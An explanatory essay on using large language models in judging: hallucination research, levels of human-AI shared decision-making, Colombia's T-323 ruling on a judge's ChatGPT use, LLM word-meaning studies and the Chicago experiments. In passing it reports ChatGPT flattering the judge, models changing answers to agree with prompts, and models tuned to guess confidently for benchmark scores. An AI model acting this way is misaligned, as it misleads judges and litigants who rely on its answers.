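# Human judges and AI in adjudication, and fair treatment of human and AI parties

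## What a fair decision requires, and how a judge and an AI system can share the work

Adjudication means making a binding decision in a dispute by applying law to facts. Courts and tribunals do this under state authority, and arbitrators do it for parties who agreed to accept their ruling. In the last few years, some of them have begun to use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer by producing likely continuations of what a user types. Judges use them to find law, summarise files and draft rulings. Hybrid adjudication is any arrangement in which a human and an AI system both contribute to one decision.

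AI use among US federal judges appears to be common but mostly occasional. Researchers at Northwestern University approached 502 randomly selected federal judges in late 2025, and 112 answered. Of those, more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work and fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Under 5% of the users used it to inform or make a decision, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Almost four in five of the judges did not reply, so the true shares could be quite different. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no judicial system today in which AI replaces human judges.

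### A withheld deposit

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and gets back $300 of her $1,200 deposit. The landlord keeps the other $900 for a stained carpet and repainting. Under the local statute (fictional, though many places have something like it), a landlord who does not deliver an itemised list of deductions within 30 days forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit. The statute also forbids deductions for ordinary wear. The list reached the tenant on day 34, but the landlord says he posted it on day 29 and that posting is enough. The tenant sues for the $900.

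She and the landlord can both demand a fair hearing. In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees one. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) examines how courts have interpreted that article.

Both sides must have their say. The tenant has to see the landlord's photographs and receipts in time to comment on them, and the landlord has to see the tenant's evidence. Lawyers add a requirement of "equality of arms", which means that neither party should have to argue at a significant disadvantage to the other.

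The judge must also have no stake in the result. This rules out a judge who is the landlord's cousin, or one under pressure from government or senior judges. Peluso Lopes would extend the requirement to the company that supplies a court's software, since a developer could leave an inconvenient line of cases out of a research tool without the judge knowing.

Courts should decide similar cases the same way, so the next tenant whose list was posted on day 29 and arrived on day 34 should get the same answer. The court must give reasons. It need not address every argument, but it must address one that decides the case, which here is whether posting counts as delivery. Someone, usually a higher court, must be able to correct a mistake.

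These guarantees matter for more than accuracy. Peluso Lopes draws on psychological research that began with laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, in which people judged a procedure fairer when it let them put their case, whatever the outcome. Later field research found that people accept a loss more readily after a procedure they think is fair. She uses these findings to challenge the common argument that courts should use AI because human judges are biased and machines would be more consistent. A consistent ruling may still fail the loser if nobody seems to have listened. This research studied human authorities, though, and its findings may not fully apply when an AI decides the case of a tenant who wants her $900 by Friday.

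The 30-day limit is a clear rule. Once the court has decided what counts as delivery and which day it happened, only one answer follows. Applying "ordinary wear" takes some judgment, but only about the condition of things like carpets. Suppose the tenant adds that this landlord withholds deposits only from people with foreign names, and that this violates her right to equal treatment. Equality is a rights principle, a broadly worded guarantee like dignity or due process. Applying such a principle requires judgment about what the guarantee is for.

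The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) says in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) that AI should not be given cases that depend on abstract principles or novel interpretation. One reason it gives is that the technology has no grasp of what is true or false, but this is a claim about capability and could soon be outdated. CEPEJ also argues that people must answer constitutional questions because these concern how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. That reason would hold however much the models improved.

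### How an LLM answers a legal question

A tenant in Leeds asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep the deposit if his list came four days late. The software splits her question into words and parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. No step requires consulting the statute. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that their answers about the law often rely on American and historic material. The tenant may get a fluent answer that is closer to California's deposit law than to England's.

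Fluent error has a statistical explanation, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out in two parts. A model first learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and they turn this into a bound:

error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones

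Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The volume and page number of an obscure landlord case look much more like a birthday than like spelling.

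The other part concerns tuning and testing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who tune for such tests get models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had a better than 50% chance of being right. CEPEJ calls hallucinations (the usual word for these plausible falsehoods) inevitable or at best something to mitigate. That is slightly too strong, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would not sell but would produce no hallucinations.

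In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often this happens with legal citations. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% wrong, the best mid-2024 GPT-4o release 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.57%. They tested nothing newer, so the figures don't establish how often the models of autumn 2026 make these errors, but they are evidence against the idea that errors simply become rarer with each release. The figures are also a lower bound, because Liu and colleagues counted only citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong case's name. They did not count three other kinds of error they catalogued from real filings: wrong page references, altered quotations, and real cases that do not support the point.

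That last kind is the hardest for a judge to catch, because a quick look-up confirms that the case exists. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Genuine support also varies in strength. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissent and a controlling statute do not justify the same claim.

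Demir also ran his own test, using 5,314 excerpts from American opinions, each with a list of candidate holdings (a holding is what a court decided). In 1,670 of them, he replaced the right holding with the option "none of these". Six LLMs picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings. The best models would probably do better, but a court with a small budget might buy models like the ones he tested.

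Products for lawyers reduce hallucinations with retrieval, in which the software first searches a legal database and then gives the results to the model. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

### Dividing the work between judge and machine

The AI system has the smallest role when it does only the research and the judge does everything else. For the deposit claim, it would fetch the statute, find cases on late lists and lay out the dates. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-authored the Northwestern survey, has an AI tool build a timeline before hearings, a job that would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. A judge who reads the cited cases will catch an invented one, but a missing case is harder to notice. If the tool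 does not return the one appellate decision holding that posting counts as delivery, nothing in its results will show that the decision is missing.

At the next level, the AI system recommends that the landlord return the $900 because the list came on day 34, and the judge can agree or refuse. The worry here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Peluso Lopes distinguishes two errors it can produce. In an omission error, the system overlooks the landlord's proof of posting and so does the judge. In a commission error, the judge follows the recommendation even though the file supports a different outcome. A heavy workload, which is common in housing courts, makes both errors more likely, even for a judge who does not much trust the system.

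The evidence on recommendations is mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check default judgments, which are rulings for a claimant whose opponent never answered. The assistant recommends whether each legal requirement is met and cites the relevant page. People using it were faster and more accurate than people working alone. They also did better than the assistant alone, possibly because people and the assistant make different mistakes. These reviewers were working through a checklist, and the answers were in the file. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, where much of the research concerns scores that predict a defendant's risk. A judge's freedom to disagree with the AI also doesn't always help the parties equally. Peluso Lopes cites bail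 research in which judges were more likely to override the algorithm and set stricter terms when the defendant was Black.

AI does more of the work when it drafts the ruling for the judge to review. Los Angeles County began testing this in early 2026 with about half a dozen civil judges and a product called Learned Hand. The judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a draft seen before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences" that position, and he said the same of drafts by human clerks. Rodriguez avoids this problem because he sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided. In the deposit case, a judge who did the same would work out whether posting is enough before reading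 two smooth pages explaining that it is not. People also often notice a bad argument when they try to write it down, and a judge who only edits loses some of that check. The parties may not know that AI was used, though CEPEJ holds that they have a right to know which elements of a ruling it assisted. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) tells readers in its headline that they won't know, and the company behind Learned Hand had not yet published its accuracy results.

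The AI system could also issue the order itself and leave a human to hear appeals. The system might order the landlord to pay $900 and give him 14 days to ask for a judge. The human then sees only the cases that losers appeal, so an error is corrected only if the loser notices it, knows about the deadline and thinks $900 is worth the trouble. CEPEJ rules this out for courts. It says that AI outputs are never binding, that access to a human judge must be meaningful, and that total automation is not allowed. Whether people have an enforceable right to a human judge is a separate legal question.

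Finally, several models could decide as a panel, with a person stepping in only when they disagree. If three models all order the refund, it is issued. Demir's results give some support to the principle. He paired the best of his LLMs with a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option and writes no text, and accepted an answer only when both chose it. Wrong citations fell by half, and the disputed items went to a human. But a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In one of Demir's examples, all six LLMs chose the same wrong holding, so a panel of those six would have agreed and no person would have stepped in. Three of the four decision models correctly chose none.

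CEPEJ would let AI do no more than propose drafts, and only in highly standardised procedures after earlier stages have gone well. It wants pilots confined to matters such as small claims in which all the evidence is documentary. The deposit dispute fits that description until the tenant raises discrimination. All of this depends on human oversight by a judge who has the power, time and information to change what the AI produced.

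### Who the parties are

Tenants and landlords are often less evenly matched than in the example so far. A tenant without a lawyer has no one to check citations, spot the missing appellate decision or ask whether AI drafted the ruling, and she may be the more typical litigant. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference put the unrepresented at three-quarters of litigants in American courts, though that was a panel's description and not a measurement.

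The landlord may be a company with 4,000 flats. It disputes deposits every week, pays for a legal database and can afford to appeal one loss to protect the next hundred deductions. If the court uses an AI system, the company will also learn how the system tends to respond sooner than any single tenant can.

The person whose case was written by AI is often the unrepresented tenant, since a chatbot may be the only advice she can get. According to Liu and colleagues, such litigants have the most to gain from AI but are the least able to spot what it makes up, because they lack commercial databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that the sparse facts and lay terms in their questions lead to more hallucination, and that the most likely failure is a model accepting the user's mistaken premise and building on it. This is a plausible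 guess rather than a finding. Automated checking is only a partial remedy. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal briefs, but its overall score implies that more than half of its alarms were false.

An AI party is an AI system in whose name someone brings a claim, or which someone says should itself be answerable. To sue, a claimant normally has to be a legal person, meaning anyone or anything the law lets hold rights and duties, which today includes humans and organisations such as companies. A legal person does not have to be human. The landlord's company can own the flat, sign the lease and be sued for the $900, although it has no body or feelings. A claimant also needs standing, which means having suffered an injury that the court can remedy. The tenant has standing because she is $900 short, but a neighbour who is angry on her behalf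 does not. No court is known to have recognised an AI system as a party, though at least one person has filed a claim on behalf of several AI systems. If someone sued over the deposit in the name of the tenant's chatbot, the claim would fail on both counts, because the chatbot is not a legal person and the money did not belong to it.

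## A Colombian health-rights ruling, and whether a chatbot can interpret a right

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide what a young autistic boy's rights to health and to a dignified life required of his health insurer, and he asked ChatGPT some of the questions. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed his ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, which reprints the whole exchange.

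The Court gives the boy and his mother the pseudonyms Emilio and Blanca. Emilio was four and was receiving psychological, occupational and speech therapy. Blanca was a single mother without a stable job, and the state's poverty register lists her in its "extreme poverty" group. In August 2022 she asked the insurer to stop charging fees for Emilio's care and to pay for transport, since he often refused to walk to therapy. When this failed, she filed a *tutela*, a fast claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right.

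The insurer answered that autism is not, strictly speaking, a mental disability, so the fee exemption for disabled people did not apply. It added that no doctor had prescribed transport. In December a municipal judge ruled for Blanca on fees and transport, but refused her request for an order covering all of Emilio's future treatment. The insurer appealed with the same arguments, and on 30 January 2023 the appeal judge upheld the ruling.

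### The four questions

The appeal ruling has eleven numbered parts. In the eighth, the judge stated the position he would take. He then listed articles of the constitution, and in the tenth part he set out a 2016 Constitutional Court decision about another autistic boy, whose insurer had also charged fees and refused transport. In the eleventh he found that the insurer had not disproved Blanca's poverty and that the fees were a barrier to Emilio's care. Only after all this did he announce that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" of his decision. He asked the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 four questions and printed them with the answers, which in shortened form were these:

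| The judge's question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from paying fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. |
| Should courts grant *tutela* claims in these cases? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health, but each case depends on its facts. |
| Is charging the fee in these cases a barrier to health care? | In some cases, especially for families with little money. |
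| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes. (The answer named no decision.) |

The exemption does not come from Law 1753 of 2015, which is Colombia's national development plan for 2014 to 2018. The Court found the rules in other sources, including a 2004 agreement of the national health council and a 2014 ministry circular. So the first answer gave the right result but cited a real law that does not support it. The judge wrote in his ruling that he had checked the information, but he would have had to read the law itself to discover the error.

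The other answers added little. The fourth cited no precedent, though the judge had already found one himself. The first and fourth both began by telling him he was right, although he had asked questions rather than made claims. None of his questions mentioned transport, the other half of the order under appeal.

ChatGPT can hardly be said to have interpreted the right to health here. A very similar precedent already covered the case, and on fees ChatGPT restated fairly settled law but cited the wrong source. The third question came closest to interpretation, because whether a fee counts as a barrier depends on what the right is for. ChatGPT answered, correctly, that a fee can be a barrier for a family with little money. That left open whether Blanca's family was in that position, which the judge had already decided.

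### When AI use breaches due process

A selection panel at the Constitutional Court did not select the case at first. Two of the Court's judges and the national ombudsman pressed for a review, partly because Colombia had no rules on how judges could use generative AI, and a second panel selected the case in June 2023. The Court heard sworn testimony from the appeal judge and received submissions from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A chamber of three judges ruled on 2 August 2024.

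The Court's test starts from the right to a "natural judge", meaning a judge to whom the law had assigned such cases before the dispute arose. The Court held that this judge must be human, inferring this from the rules on who may hold judicial office, such as those requiring a law degree and Colombian citizenship. Letting an AI system decide a case, however simple, therefore breaches due process. A judge also breaches it by using AI in place of human reasoning to interpret facts, weigh evidence, write reasons or decide.

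The argument from job requirements is weak on its own, because whoever wrote the requirements was not choosing between people and machines. The Court also predicts that a machine judge would create insoluble problems for protecting rights, and it cites the European Union's AI regulation, which reserves the final decision for people.

AI can also breach due process through the reasons a judge gives. Colombian law treats reasons as false if they openly depart from what the evidence proves. The Court applied this rule to AI, so a ruling may be invalid if the judge misses a hallucination and includes it in the reasoning. Hidden bias could also compromise a judge's independence without the judge or the parties noticing. Two civil society groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, told the Court that models are trained on far more material about rich countries than poor ones, and so might favour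 American or European case law.

Judges may still use AI to manage files, search case law, and correct or summarise long texts, as long as a person checks the result. They may not use it to create content, interpret evidence or solve cases.

The Corte Constitucional found no breach on these facts. It held that the appeal judge had used ChatGPT improperly, but that his decision was fully valid because he had analysed the law, the precedent and the facts before consulting the chatbot. The Court relied on his testimony and on the order of the parts in his ruling. That order is weak evidence, since a judge who had consulted ChatGPT first could have written the same eleven parts afterwards. The municipal judge had reached the same result in December, apparently without a chatbot, which gives the Court's conclusion some support.

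The wrong statute is a harder problem because, under the Court's own test, a false source in the reasons can invalidate a ruling. This ruling survived because the judge's own reasons were enough to support the result. That was sensible for Emilio, who had nothing to gain from starting again. But it is unclear what should happen when a judge writes two thin paragraphs of reasons and ChatGPT writes the next six.

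On 8 March 2024, three of the Court's staff also put the questions to ChatGPT 3.5, using separate devices and accounts. None of them got the unqualified yes that appears in the ruling. One used the judge's exact words and got the answer that exemptions vary by country and that the user should consult the local health system. Another began each question by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and got a reference to Law 100 of 1993 and a warning that the exemption might depend on the disability and the family's finances. The third claimed to be a law student and got a list of factors and a reference to a different law.

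This test was very small, with one run of each version, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the thirteen months since the ruling. But it was enough to show what the Court wanted to show, that the parties can't tell from a printed question and answer how easily the answer could have been different.

The Court allows judges to ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, but not how to resolve a case. Judges must treat the answers as risky. The second of the four questions, whether courts should grant such claims, seems to break this rule.

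### What Colombian judges must now do

The appeal judge told the parties that he had used AI and printed every question and answer. The Constitutional Court acknowledged his good faith but found that he had not been transparent enough. A judge must also explain how the system works and what its limits are, show that he or she knows how to use it, say what part the output played in the decision, and justify using AI at all. The Court noted that judges' use of these tools had come to light only when the judges declared it. This gives judges a reason to conceal their use of AI, because the Court may never find out about it and publicly corrected a judge who disclosed everything.

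He also failed to meet the requirement of responsibility, which includes verifying what the AI system produces. The Court also required judges to make sure a system's training data are recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia, and told them to avoid "black box" systems, whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Read strictly, these rules would exclude nearly every commercial chatbot, since a judge in Cartagena cannot examine what OpenAI trained its model on. The judge did meet the privacy requirement, because he typed in nothing about Emilio or his medical history.

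These three duties come first in a list of twelve principles. The others are no substitution of human reasoning, serious verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability. Several overlap. Human control is the most concrete for the parties, because it lets them learn how the court used AI and challenge the result before a human authority. The Court suggested that judges apply its reasoning beyond Emilio's case, including in other kinds of dispute.

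It also gave the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, four months to issue guidelines on generative AI. At a minimum, the guidelines had to forbid using AI to replace a judge's reasoning, list the permitted uses, require clear language and identify a human responsible for each use. The council sent the ruling to judicial staff nationwide on 23 September 2024 with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

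Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks who is responsible for an error in a judgment written with the help of AI, the judge who signs it or the program's maker. Under the Court's principles, the judge is responsible. The Court also considered whether ChatGPT could count as a co-author of the ruling and decided that it could not, because it is not a person.

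### Asking a chatbot what words mean

The line between describing and deciding is useful but rough. A judge might ask an LLM to list arguments, report how people use a word, or choose between values. In the deposit case, she could ask for arguments that posting a list counts as delivering it. She could also ask whether people would call a faded carpet "ordinary wear", or whether withholding deposits from people with foreign names violates their right to equal treatment.

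Listing arguments is the easiest use to defend because the judge can check each argument and reject the bad ones, although a missing argument is as hard to notice as a missing case. There is some evidence that LLMs can do related work. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which LLMs read earlier cases and explained how courts had interpreted a term, doing about as well as human experts. But the experiment tested only the collection of existing interpretations, and Luo and colleagues did not check whether rewording the request changed the result.

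Reporting how people use words has attracted more attention, largely because of Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge who wrote about it in two concurrences in 2024. A concurrence is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome, so neither requires other judges to follow his approach.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the court had to consider whether James Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom asked LLMs for the ordinary meaning of the word. Many American judges are textualists, who try to read legal words as ordinary people would have understood them when they were written. They usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. Newsom argued that LLMs can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads. He thought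 they were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documented the research. He wanted judges to use them as one tool among several.

The question in *United States v. Deleon* was whether "physically restrained" covers threatening someone with a gun so that they stay where they are. Newsom again asked LLMs for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. This time he described a "valuable auxiliary role" for them alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

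Purushothama and colleagues doubt that LLMs work the way Newsom's argument requires. A model that answers a question about "landscaping" is probably imitating what people have written about the word in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, rather than surveying how people use it in the training text. If so, a judge who consults a dictionary and then a chatbot may be getting the same evidence twice.

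A judge might not care how an LLM reached its answer if the answer reliably matched what people think. Two law professors, David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, argue on similar practical grounds that an LLM need not be perfect to interpret contracts, since a good enough one would still be cheaper and more consistent than the present system. That would matter a great deal to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, but the argument depends on the models being consistent.

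Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 scenarios that earlier researchers had written from real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages his GPS unit. Native English speakers in the United States had already said whether the policyholder was covered, with about 30 answers per scenario. The team gave 15 models the same facts and policies but worded the question in nine ways. Some versions asked "yes or no" and others "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order.

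Fifteen models answered questions about 138 scenarios, each worded nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced consistent answers across all the wordings. One version of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, changed its share of "covered" answers by 64 percentage points when the statement it was asked whether it agreed with was phrased negatively.

That count of nine is harsher than it sounds, because a single odd answer out of nine counts as a failure. Some wordings also contain a double negative ("do you disagree that he is not covered?"), which people might get wrong too, and the human participants did not face all nine. But when the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining answers were unanimous in only about a third of cases. The models also differed a lot from one another, as a selection of them shows:

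| Model | Scenarios (of 138) with the same answer in at least 8 of 9 wordings | Best fit with human answers (R²) | Share of human majorities predicted with that wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama-70B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 19 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 34 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Always answering "covered" | n/a | n/a | 61% |

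R² measures how much of the variation in the human answers the model's probabilities account for, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4's 0.60 is a moderate fit, from the best of the nine wordings. With one other wording, the tuned Llama-70B had a negative correlation, so it tended to lean towards "covered" where people leaned against it.

GPT-4's 83% is well above the 61% that a judge would get by always answering "covered", but it still disagreed with the human majority in roughly 23 of the 138 scenarios. Some of those may be close calls, where the human majority was narrow. The 83% is generous, though, because the researchers used the human answers to set the probability at which a scenario counted as "covered", and a judge would not have those answers. Consistency alone isn't worth much, since the tuned Llama-8B was more consistent than most models but denied coverage in all 138 scenarios when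 asked the plain yes-or-no question.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The experiment included no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and it took each model's first word as its answer. Purushothama and colleagues accept that newer systems might do better. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave case summaries to commercial models with a reasoning step and asked which party should win. The same model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. That task involved every issue in a case rather than the meaning of one word, but the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning solves the problem.

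*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) also describes evidence on the other side, from research on an old classroom puzzle about a sign that bans vehicles from a park. One group asked an LLM what percentage of the public would call a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects vehicles. Others compared the numerical representations that models use for words, to see how close "bicycle" is to "vehicle". The results of both methods correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Asking an LLM to predict a survey may therefore work better than asking it for a verdict, although this research tested only the word "vehicle".

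Unstable answers also affect fairness between the parties. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. A landlord with 4,000 flats could have its lawyers try fifty wordings of the question about the carpet and file the best result, while the tenant would probably file the first answer she got. Newsom's proposal to document the research helps only if the record includes all fifty results.

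### Choosing between values

Better models would not answer Pruss and Allen's main objection. They argue that even if an LLM could accurately predict public opinion about a word, interpretation would not become an empirical matter, because a judge would still have to choose what to ask and how much weight to give the answer. If the model predicted that 70% of people would call an ambulance a vehicle, the judge would still have to decide whether to consider the word in general, the word on a park sign, or the harm the sign is meant to prevent.

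One of their examples predates judges' use of chatbots. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the rule requiring masks on public transport. The case depended on the word "sanitation", which she took to have two dictionary senses, cleaning things and keeping things clean. She held that only the second would cover masks, and found from a large collection of texts that the first was more common. Other researchers analysed the word's ordinary meaning themselves and reached the opposite conclusion. More data on usage did not remove the need to judge which sense the statute used.

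Pruss and Allen also deny that following public opinion about words makes a ruling more democratic. This seems correct for rights, but less clearly so for insurance. A company that sells insurance to ordinary people should arguably expect courts to ask what an ordinary buyer would think "landscaping" covers, and evidence about usage is relevant to that question even if it doesn't settle it. But the tenant who says her landlord discriminates would need the right to equal treatment even more if most people in her town thought his policy was acceptable.

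Two American law professors, Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, have asked chatbots to decide US constitutional cases. They write, in a phrase that Pruss and Allen quote, that using LLMs raises "substantially the same theoretical issues that confront human interpreters". Some judges look for what a constitutional text meant to the public when it became law, while others give more weight to precedent or present consequences. A judge who consults a chatbot has to tell it which method to use or accept the one its training favours, and in either case somebody has to defend that method.

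Counter-arguments are a further difficulty. Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs changed their answers when the prompt invited them to agree. Lawyers write every brief to persuade the court to agree, and the court normally receives one from each side. A judge can rightly change her mind after a good reply, but a model's change of answer is only useful if it depends on the quality of the reply. Testing that requires some independent view of which reply was better. For insurance scenarios, researchers can compare a model's answers with survey answers. But no survey can establish how much an insurer must spend to respect a child's right to health, so the evidence on word meanings gives little support for leaving that choice to a model.

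The Corte Constitucional had to make this kind of choice about Emilio's transport. Colombia's standard health coverage does not include ordinary travel within a city, so families usually pay for it. Earlier decisions had made insurers pay when the family could not afford the journey and missing it would endanger the patient's health or dignity. The Court applied this rule to Emilio and an adult travelling with him. It had also asked Blanca how the earlier order was working. She replied that clinics often did not know about the fee exemption, so she had to chase the paperwork herself. She also said the insurer was paying for trips to therapy but not to specialists. The Court ordered the insurer to inform the clinics and to cover all the medical trips Emilio's autism required, for as long as his family could not afford them.

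## The Chicago experiments that gave judges' cases to AI

The judge in Cartagena had decided Emilio's case before he consulted ChatGPT, so his ruling is little evidence of how an LLM would decide a whole case. To test this, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave LLMs two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

### A war-crimes appeal

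Holger Spamann of Harvard and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin adapted the first case from a real appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They portrayed the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and had the lower court's decision either follow precedent or conflict with it. This "2 x 2" design produces four versions of the case, which lets researchers separate the effect of the defendant's portrayal from the effect of precedent.

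Spamann and Klöhn had tried the case on 31 federal judges and, separately, on law students. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade press, the model received the facts, the legal background, the relevant statutes and a summary of earlier decisions, and then had to uphold or overturn the decision. The judges responded to the defendant and GPT-4o responded to the precedent, which gives this pattern across the four versions:

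| Version of the case | Federal judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, decision fits precedent | Leaned towards the defendant | Leaned towards upholding |
| Unsympathetic defendant, decision fits precedent | Leaned against the defendant | Leaned towards upholding |
| Sympathetic defendant, decision conflicts with precedent | Leaned towards the defendant | Leaned towards overturning |
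| Unsympathetic defendant, decision conflicts with precedent | Leaned against the defendant | Leaned towards overturning |

These are tendencies, and the groups were small. With 31 judges, each version had about eight, so one judge changing her mind would move that version's result by around 12 percentage points. The precedent was also weak, according to a summary of the original experiment that Bownds (2017) reprints in *Decision-making*, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily defying the law.

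Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning one who decides by the stated rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. The law students had been formalists too.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* describes prompts ranging from asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule to telling it to consider sympathy. The prompts could get GPT-4o to mention the sympathetic facts, but it then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with prompting, and the abstract revised that October reports no success.

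The experiment can't establish their post's conclusion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. (Claude, Anthropic's LLM, drafted the post from the paper, and the two professors lightly edited it.) The prompts may have failed because of how OpenAI trained this particular model, and other models do respond to instructions about values. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reprints the abstract of an experiment in which Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim gave LLMs the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) and similar dilemmas. GPT-4 favoured the best total outcome and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, which rule out some acts however much good they would do. A later OpenAI model, o3-mini, followed that instruction but would not balance the two approaches when asked to. Of the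 models from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most responsive to instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers. Trolley problems are very different from appeals, but a court that wanted its AI system to weigh mercy might well find that its instructions worked with only some products.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second case was a dispute about a car accident, which Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide. The accident happened in one state, both parties lived in another, and the judge sat in a third. The judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, and the choice could mean a cap on the injured person's damages.

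Klerman and Spamann varied where the judge sat, which of the two states the accident happened in and which the parties lived in, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. A judge in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a clear rule like the 30-day limit in the deposit case. A judge in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard that leaves more discretion. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

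Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, and kept this scoring. A decision followed the law if it chose the state shown here, and was an error if it chose the other:

| Where the judge sits | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

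The sympathetic party does not appear in the table because sympathy was legally irrelevant.

GPT-5 followed the law every time. The judges did so in 52% of cases, or about 32 of the 61, and *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an article on a French site for software developers, points out that a coin toss would have done about as well. Posner and Saran tried other models too, and Computertrends gives their scores:

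| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

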